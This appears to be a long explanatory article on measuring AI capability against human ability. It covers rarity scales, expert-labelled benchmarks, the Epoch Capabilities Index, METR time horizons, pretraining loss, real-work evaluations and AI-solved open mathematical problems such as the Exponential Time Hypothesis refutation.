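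Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from published results of school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. One language model rates how demanding each question is on each dimension. Other models estimate the whole world's success rate from a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. The researchers can check these estimates only within their data, by having the models predict a full group's results from those of a subgroup.

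In the check, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average on one set of reasoning tests. On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so by that measure the models made the estimates worse.

The factor by which each level was rarer than the one before also varied widely. It was about 32 for the volume of material in a task, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension, where tasks rated as harder were barely rarer. Romero and colleagues take this as a reason to rewrite some of the levels.

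Even a perfectly calibrated scale runs out of people. The table assumes a base of ten and a world of eight billion.

| Level | People who could do the task | Random people to test for ten expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 million | 1,000 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 1 million |
| 8 | 80 | 1 billion |
| 9 | 8 | 10 billion, more than there are |
| 10 | Fewer than one | 100 billion |

The scale ends at $\log_{10}(8 \times 10^9)$, about 9.9, where exactly one person can do the task. If nobody can, $p$ is zero and the level is infinite, whether the task is slightly or far beyond the best person alive. Level 12 would mean a task that one person in a trillion can do, or one person across 125 worlds as populous as this one. Since there are no such worlds to test, a number found by extending the line would rest on the same sort of guess as extending chess players' error curve past 2800. In practice,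 levels become hard to measure well below 9.9, since even level 5 would require testing a million randomly chosen people.

Rarity is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Speaking a language that has 800 speakers is at level 7, although any child raised among those speakers would learn it. Reading chest X-rays is a rare skill mainly because few people train for it. If schools taught radiology, CheXNet's level would fall even if the program stayed the same.

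### When experts supply the answers

Calibrating any of these scales requires knowing which answers are right. David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that calibration fails for systems near or above the level of the people who supply the answers. His example is a chess test from 1970 in which grandmasters grade a program's moves. It would have ranked programs correctly for decades but stopped working by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Chess programs can be ranked by playing one another instead, but radiology programs can't be compared that way.

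Suppose 100 patients in a set of scans have cancer, and the experts who label the scans can see 80 of the tumours. A program that copies the experts exactly gets an F1 score of 1. A program that finds all 100 has a precision of 0.8 according to the labels and a score of 0.89. A third program that finds the experts' 80 tumours and wrongly flags 20 healthy patients also scores 0.89. The test therefore ranks the best program below the copy and level with the one that raises false alarms. CheXNet's test had this weakness because the radiologists' labels were the only evidence of who was ill.

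Manheim also argues that even when every label is correct, if the best people and the best system both get nearly everything right, the scores can't show whether the system is equal to them or far better. For example, ten models from 2026 all score 98.5 percent on the original ARC puzzles, about what the two individual testers achieved. The same ten range from 89.2 to 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and on ARC-AGI-3 one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores 35 percent while another, GPT-6.2, scores 100 percent.

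Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the same idea as a formula. A question of difficulty $\theta$ separates the leading systems, whose ability is $c$, by an amount

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z),$$

where $\phi$ peaks when difficulty equals ability, and $z$ is how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their systems to it. Questions well below a system's level tell nobody anything. Writing harder ones takes people who can work at that level, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of such questions rises ever faster. This is a model of the problem more than evidence for it, but it fits ARC's history of replacing each test as systems caught up.

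The argument is weaker where a right answer is easier to recognise than to find. An expert who overlooked a tumour may see it once a program marks the spot, and a second look at disputed scans would then correct the labels. A computer can check a mathematical proof without any expert judgement. Manheim accepts that some fields have such checks, but he worries about the rest, and about tumours that no person can see even when shown where to look. He notes that some of the patients whom the program flagged will later develop a cancer that doctors can diagnose, so following them up could show that the program was right. With treatments, follow-up may fail too, because doctors would refuse a prescription that looked wrong and never learn whether it would have worked.

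Outcomes can have ceilings too. Manheim considers driverless cars safer than human drivers because they have fewer accidents. But they have to obey the speed limit, so their accident record can't show whether they would still be safer at speeds no person could manage.

### Cancers that appear later

A Swedish breast-screening trial carried out the kind of check that Manheim thought unlikely. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening with AI, compared with 73.8 percent without it. The rest were "interval cancers", which doctors diagnosed before the next screening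 was due. False alarms were no more common with AI.

In this trial, missing a tumour counts against a reader if the tumour is discovered later, even if no radiologist could see it on the scan. The trial therefore supports a ranking that doesn't depend on radiologists' opinions of the images, at least between screening with AI and screening without it. Screening with AI also ranks higher on workload, since interim results showed that it cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

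The size of the advantage is harder to state. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the detection rates, this implies that for every 74 cancers found at screening and 26 found later without AI, the same number of women screened with AI would have about 95 and 23. Screening with AI found about 21 more cancers, but only three fewer appeared later. The women were assigned at random, so the two groups probably started with about the same number of tumours. Presumably, then, the group without AI had similar cancers to most of the extra 21, still undiscovered when the count ended.

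If those hidden tumours count as missed, radiologists without AI found only about 62 percent of the cancers, and the gap grows from 7 percentage points to 18. But some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, and finding those is no advantage. Only longer follow-up can show how many of the extra cancers were that slow.

The trial also doesn't rank the program against a radiologist, because the program never worked alone. Radiologists could dismiss a marked area if they saw no tumour there, so the results would only partly reflect any ability to find tumours that people can't see. To test for that ability, researchers would have to record the program's own assessment of every scan, including those the radiologists overruled, and compare it years later with who had developed cancer.

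## One number for general ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR time horizons

Chess, programming contests and X-ray reading each test one kind of ability. Discussions of general AI progress now mostly rely on two numbers that combine results from many tasks. The research group Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index from scores on dozens of benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes time horizons, which measure the task length at which a model fails half the time.

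### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across mental tests as different as vocabulary and reaction time. Spearman explained the pattern by a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores.

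If every test score is a mixture of the general factor and something specific to the test, the correlation between two tests should be the product of their correlations with the factor. For example, if a vocabulary test correlates with the factor at 0.8 and a puzzle test at 0.7, the two tests should correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Ten tests have 45 correlations between them, and the theory has to reproduce all 45 from only ten numbers, each test's correlation with the factor. For people, it does this fairly well. An IQ score estimates a person's position on the general factor and predicts school marks and job performance better than chance, though far from perfectly.

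AI models show much the same pattern. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so one number can summarise most of its results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which two components explained most of the variation in scores. The larger was general ability. The other, which the analyst called "Claudiness", was a pattern common among Anthropic's Claude models of doing well at coding but poorly at vision and mathematics.

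A general factor describes how members of a group differ from one another. Nearly every adult can tie a shoelace, so a shoelace test would add almost nothing to the general factor in people, even if robots did badly on it. The general factor in AI benchmarks comes from differences between models, so it may not be the same as the one in people.

### From benchmark scores to a gap in ability

The index uses item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation for the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$:

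$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, the number Epoch AI publishes, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The logistic curve $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how fast scores rise around that point.

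Turning the equation round gives a model's capability from its score $s$:

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Epoch AI's own illustration uses WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, and the original ARC-AGI puzzles, with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. Suppose that model A scores 59 percent on WeirdML and model B scores 25 percent on ARC-AGI. Then

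$$C_A = 145.4 + \frac{\ln(0.59/0.41)}{0.08} \approx 150, \qquad C_B = 145.4 + \frac{\ln(0.25/0.75)}{0.21} \approx 140.$$

Model A is ten points ahead of the other model, although no benchmark has been run on both. Benchmarks also differ in slope, so going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

The difficulties and slopes aren't known in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, using models that have taken several of the same benchmarks. There are 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. A ten-point gap is therefore half the distance between those two models.

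If every benchmark had the same slope, Epoch AI's formula would have the same form as the Elo formula, whose slope is $\ln(10)/400$, about 0.006, against every opponent. On Epoch AI's index, the slope varies by benchmark, so ten more points multiply the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

Near-copies of a player distort Elo ratings, and the index has a similar fault. It treats each benchmark's average score as one result, whereas ordinary item response theory uses right and wrong answers to single questions. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its weight.

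Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives recent index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer versions of Astra and Fable now lead the index. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores from benchmarks in a single field, and these change the order. Astra reaches 170 in mathematics but trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

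### How METR fits a time horizon

A time horizon has a more familiar unit, the time people take to do a task. METR has over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of these tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates.

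A model then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $\beta$ is the slope. The time horizon $h$ is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Suppose that a model's horizon is two hours and that its odds of success halve whenever tasks double in length. It should then succeed at two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 percent reliability would be only half an hour.

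METR's time horizon uses the same equation as the index, with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans as the difficulty. The two measures agree well for models that have both. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained 85 percent of the variation in log horizons for models left out of the fit. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points on the index roughly matched one doubling of the horizon when the index came out.

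A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread it as the time a model can work on its own, but models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Task length is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

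The time horizon estimates are rough. In January 2026 METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because an unlucky choice of tasks would shift all their horizons in the same direction. METR (2026) also re-estimated 14 models that month after moving to a larger set of tasks, and the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals.

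### The tasks run out

METR can estimate a horizon from the logistic curve only if the model fails a good number of tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, METR can tell that its horizon is long, but can hardly tell whether it is 20 hours or 100. Chess engines near perfect play and models with full marks on ARC-AGI-3 pose the same problem.

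Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the existing human times took several researcher-years to collect and are still incomplete. The commenter expects the effort to grow exponentially with task length while the results become less valid, since most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained. The commenter thinks that at some point maintaining the time horizon in its original form is no longer worthwhile.

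METR has since broadened its methods. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds a new statistical method called MCI and diagnostic checks on the time horizon. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR has also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, which concerns the effects of models rather than the length of test tasks.

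### Lewis's argument about the gaps

Epoch AI calls its scale linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index. In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that the gaps on both this scale and METR's should not be taken literally.

His argument about the index starts with the logistic curve, which converts benchmark scores into distances. A different curve would give different distances. For example, one model might improve from 50 to 60 percent on a benchmark and another from 88 to 98. If scores rise linearly with capability, the two gains are equal. On the logistic curve, the second gain is nearly five times the first.

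The data do not show which curve is right. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent and found that it predicted unseen scores as well as the logistic curve did, with an $R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864. Lewis himself considers this a fairly minor problem, because any sensible curve gives similar overall results. Even replacing each model's index value with its rank changes little, since the two correlate at about 0.97.

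His more serious objection is that benchmarks change along with the models, because their designers want to separate current models. If models improve by equal steps each year, but each year's new benchmarks cover a narrower range of ability than the last, the same step produces a larger jump in scores and progress appears to speed up. Item response theory can correct for this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes. But the correction assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape once it has been shifted and stretched, and real benchmarks vary more than that. One might have many easy questions and a handful of nearly impossible ones. If analysts drop the assumption and let each benchmark have its own rising curve, they can rank the models but can't measure the distances between them.

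Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for a change of pace. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a combined mathematics score. On these three measures, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, WeirdML, showed a steady trend.

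Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration comes from the tests. Many benchmarks released since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are especially strong, and their slopes are about one and a half times as steep as those of older benchmarks. WeirdML is a single test throughout, so a change of benchmarks could not affect its trend. Epoch AI offers another explanation for the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, which is that the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained their models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

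Both explanations fit the results and could be partly right. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and training is easiest. Faster progress is well supported in those fields, but not in general ability.

Like the index, the time horizon joins different sets of tasks, which makes the agreement between them weaker evidence. METR's shortest tasks come from one collection and most of the longer ones from another. Lewis argues that the second collection separates models more sharply, so steady improvement would look faster once models reached it. In support, he notes that changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25 percent, though more successes should not lower a measure of ability. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses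 50 percent at a shorter task length.

### Doubled horizons and doubled ability

Time horizons do have a true zero and a real unit, so one horizon can be twice as long as another. Lewis denies that this means twice the ability. He cites horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability rose in proportion to the horizon, that 426-minute gain would have been a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI, from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

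Measurement error could explain some of this, and at 80 percent reliability the upgrade was only about 40 percent as large as all the progress before it. But any exponential trend will eventually produce steps of this kind. Lewis notes that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all the progress before it, at both levels of reliability.

He suggests that the growth is exponential because the time a person needs for a task multiplies as the task gets harder for them. An adult who knows the times tables answers a multiplication question instantly, while a child has to calculate, and a question from a doctoral examination might take the same adult weeks. Few would conclude that a doctoral student is thousands of times better at mathematics than that adult. On METR's tasks, a model's horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percent of tasks it solves, so a steady rise in the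 share of tasks solved is also an exponential rise in the horizon.

The Opus upgrade looks ordinary on a logarithmic scale, where it is 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5. But nothing in the data requires a logarithmic scale. Someone who wants to know how much paid work a model could take over might reasonably count in hours, since employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis's examples persuade only people who already think Opus 4.6 was a modest improvement, but that is enough to show that the horizon alone doesn't establish the size of a gain in ability.

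Lewis accepts that a higher score is evidence of a better model, and that people can often tell a large gap from a small one, as they can when comparing how democratic countries are. He denies only that the size of a gap is meaningful to the exact point. For everyday purposes, he considers economic measures the least bad summary, because a doubling of unemployment matters whatever "capability" means.

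Epoch AI's case for the index doesn't depend on the exact spacing either. The index allows comparisons across years, which single benchmarks can't provide because models soon reach their ceilings. It is also reasonably stable: when Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, the median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 in the paper's original units, compared with 0.55 from the full set, and 95 percent of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The scores predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. These checks support the index as a good summary of how models do on benchmarks, but they don't resolve Lewis's objection, because all the repeated fits used the same logistic curve.

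### A number from training

Another candidate, the pretraining loss, uses no test questions. AI developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text, and the loss measures how poor its predictions are on text it has not seen. Lower is better, and zero would mean perfect prediction. The loss has a fixed unit and can be calculated without assuming a curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed the loss, in the equivalent form of perplexity, as a shared measure for all developers.

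The OpenAI figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. That ratio is meaningful for loss, but whether ability also grew seven times as fast depends on how ability relates to loss, which nobody has established.

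Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to limit development. The main drawback for ranking is that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A developer could also change the loss by altering the training data or the format of the test. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news page oaoage, lists some of the paper's examples, with approximate losses beside scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index.

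| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and ranks third. The loss therefore fails to give even the order of finished models when their later training differs. (Anthropic's index uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, its values are not directly comparable with the public ones.)

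### The order at real work

If the index measures general ability, models that tie on it should do about equally well at work outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI has tested this on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use tools, and people grade the results as they would a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent in the October round.

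The November round covered six models, including the successors of those two. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie at the top of the index. This shows that models that tie on the index can differ greatly in usefulness to a particular employer, but a 17-point difference on one organisation's tasks doesn't measure a gap in general ability.

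Other employers might find the opposite. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 work tasks, despite its poor results in software engineering. Their benchmark covers 11 fields that they consider the most valuable for leading models, including chip design, law and finance, and deliberately leaves out others, such as government and real estate. The order of the two models differs between the two sets of tasks, and choosing which tasks to include has the same effect as choosing how to weight them.

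These reversals involve models with similar scores. The index is much more dependable when scores are far apart, so it can rank generations of models with some confidence, but not the current leaders. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, are more than a unit apart on Ho and colleagues' original scale, which is about two years of progress at the rate they estimated, and most users could tell which is better without a benchmark.

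Hong's study also compares models with people. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Epoch AI's researchers are a demanding reference group, and these are the tasks they know best. Even so, the models that lead the index ranked below some ordinary working professionals in late 2026.

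### Where people would go on these scales

Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's chart has a line marked "human". Putting one on the index looks simple, because many benchmarks have human scores that could go into the equation. On the original ARC puzzles, the average online worker solved 60.2 percent. With the difficulty and slope given above, that corresponds to an index value of about 147, a little below GPT-5. The two testers who solved 97 and 98 percent would be at 162 and 164, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. (These people did not all solve the same puzzles, so the values are only illustrative.)

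Adding a second benchmark makes it hard to place a person on the index. A model at 147 should score about 53 percent on WeirdML. An average adult, who cannot program, would score close to zero, and would do no better on FrontierMath's mathematics problems. The equation would then place the same person far below models that are years out of date. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, and many adults would not meet that condition. Combining the scores of the best specialists in each field would give high scores on every benchmark, but they would describe a group of experts rather than any one person.

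When test designers compare two groups of people on one scale, they check that members of both groups with the same overall ability do about equally well on each question. Models and people would fail that check on many benchmarks. Lewis thinks that each group has its own general factor and that the two correlate only weakly. If people took AI benchmarks, or models took IQ tests, he expects that a common factor would still appear but explain much less of the variation in scores. He adds that people's abilities would look uneven to a bat, because people see much better than bats but are much worse at sonar.

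He gives no figure for the correlation, and measuring it would require giving the same tests to the models and to a large and varied sample of people. The uneven results on ARC and WeirdML are some evidence for his view. If he is right, a model's lead on the index shows that it is further along the dimension on which models differ. A person could be behind on that dimension and still do many things that most people can do and models can't.

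METR measures time horizons in human working time but doesn't rank people on the scale. One could give its paid experts a horizon of their own by finding the task length at which half of their attempts succeed. Lewis puts it at about an hour and a half. Opus 4.6's horizon, at 719 minutes, would then be eight times as long as that of experienced professionals. He rejects the conclusion that such models are many times better engineers, and the test conditions support his view. The experts worked quickly on unfamiliar problems, while an employee can spend days on a task and ask colleagues for help.

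A time horizon also depends on whose completion times are used. On tasks that involved maintaining METR's own code, its staff were about ten times as fast as the outside experts. If that ratio held for every task, using staff times would shrink a 12-hour horizon to a little over an hour without any change in the model. This would change the apparent gap between models and people but not the order of the models.

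The scale also cannot extend far beyond human ability, because every task on it needs a figure for how long a human takes to complete it. Lewis asks what the horizon would have been for an average physicist to discover general relativity in 1915. If no person could finish a task, METR would have no length to plot for it, even if a model solved it in minutes.

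## Mathematics: problems no person had solved

In mathematics, a test can include problems no person has solved, because people can recognise a correct proof that none of them managed to find. On the day of the 2026 World Cup final, an AI model solved a problem open since 1939. The solution had been verified by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Solving an Old Math Problem*.

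### Finding a proof and checking one

A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by accepted rules. A proof can be checked by going through its steps in order, but finding one means choosing among an enormous number of possible chains, most of which do not reach the desired result.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has a companion set of unsolved problems, chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can check a proposed grid in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but it can't find one by trying every possible grid, because the number of grids has more than 134,000 digits.

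Most theorems don't come down to a single object like this. Mathematicians can instead write the proof in the formal language of a program such as Lean, which accepts it only if every step follows. This mostly removes Manheim's worry about experts who supply the answers, since nobody has to know the answer in advance.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, though this can be easy. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the statement of one theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, takes nine lines and uses a standard definition. Writing the proof in Lean can be laborious even where the mathematics is trivial. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in the Computational Complexity blog post *Complexity and Lean* (2026), describes a step so obvious that he had left it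 out of his written proof, but very complicated to formalise. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of the kind of result he was calling hard, and he added that readers should perhaps ignore him.

### Thirty-two of the hundred

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. People had therefore resolved at most 31 in 34 years, or fewer than one a year, and the recent pace is at least 70 times as fast.

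In late July, researchers announced that two conjectures, 30 and 153 years old, were false, and on 1 August OpenAI published ten advances its model found using about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

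Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, according to djbinder, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues also found a share of about a fifth in OpenAI's October release, 78 out of 372. These figures are evidence against the suspicion, reasonable after July, that AI was mainly good at counterexamples. A computer can search for a single number that refutes a claim about all numbers, but proving the claim takes an argument that covers every case.

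Mentions measure attention, which is only loosely related to difficulty or importance. They also accumulate while a problem stays open, so the list probably leans towards problems that people had long failed to solve, and it may undercount the problems people did solve. Even if the true human rate were five times higher, the recent pace would still be 14 times as fast. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare problems in pairs for importance and ranks them from the results, much as Elo ranks players from games. OpenAI's October results concerned 90 of its 500 problems.

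The same release shows that the model failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. By the company's own account, 63 percent of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases, so the model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems. Three of the proofs were soon withdrawn and 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Only 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof.

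### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of the autumn's results concerns the gap between finding a solution and checking it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of switches can be positioned to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule specifies positions for three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its specified position. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the list. Finding a setting that works may take far longer, because $n$ switches have $2^n$ settings, about a thousand for ten switches and $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for a hundred.

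Clever algorithms skip most of the settings. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the record in August 2026 was about $1.307^n$ steps for $n$ switches, or some 400 billion for a hundred. This is still exponential, since it equals $2^{0.386n}$. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

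OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm, for $n$ switches and $m$ rules, as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

where each $O$ stands for "up to a constant factor". The first part grows slowly enough to ignore. In the exponent of the second, $n$ is multiplied by the fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Whatever $c$ one picks, the exponent eventually drops below $cn$, so no constant can do what the hypothesis requires.

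The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 at 65,536 switches and reaches a half only when the number of switches has 78 digits. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting unless there are at least $2^{131071}$ switches and rules, far more than any computer could store. The refutation removes the support from many theorems that assumed the hypothesis, but it doesn't help anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem faster. It also doesn't settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

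OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and Szeider confirmed that its formal statement expresses the intended result. Anthropic posted its own refutation a day after OpenAI. According to *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. By 28 October, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had both posted follow-up proofs, aiming for simplicity instead of the best bound. Cook (2026) reports an even simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, a month after the first.

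The original proof was much harder to read than to check with Lean. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable. He, Paturi and their colleague Ryan Williams prepared a clearer version before the release, without pay. They also plan to produce a proof that people can follow from start to finish. Anthropic's paper is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

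A person can also check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student confirming every step of a difficult proof, then being unable to explain the intuition when his adviser asked. But the quick follow-ups on 3-SAT suggest that this proof was within human reach once somebody had shown the approach. For 27 years people had lacked the idea, and perhaps the belief that there was one to find, since many theorists had built on the hypothesis.

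### What the human record can rank

On unsolved problems, an AI system is compared with the whole mathematical profession. In *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, Saunders (2026) discusses a guess that 250,000 living people have doctorates in mathematics and finds it plausible. Earlier generations also failed to solve many of the famous problems. A system that solves one has done better on it than the best person who ever tried. This is a stricter standard than in chess, where an engine has to beat only the players of its day.

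Solving a problem no person had solved is a stricter test when more people have tried the problem. Some of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI used may have had only a few serious attempts, and solving those could reflect patience more than depth. Patience is a weak explanation for solving the Riemann hypothesis or the other problems near the top of djbinder's list.

The machines also built on people's earlier work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned. Living mathematicians had access to the same earlier papers, so this doesn't invalidate the ranking, but it makes the comparison less fair to people who died before those papers appeared.

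A list of open problems also can't show people outperforming a system, because people have failed to solve every problem on it. The results therefore establish superiority on the problems the system solved, but not dominance. Researchers could look for problems on which mathematicians do better by collecting theorems that people proved without AI after a model's training data ended, and counting how many the model fails to prove.

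### Why the count has no unit

Solving 32 problems instead of 16 doesn't necessarily show twice the ability, because the problems may differ in difficulty. Before anyone solves a problem, the only evidence of its difficulty is who has tried and failed, and for how long. The rarity scale of Romero and colleagues places every unsolved problem at infinity, so it can't rank them by difficulty. A solution can also change how difficult a problem seems. The Exponential Time Hypothesis looked formidable after 27 years, but less so once an elementary refutation existed.

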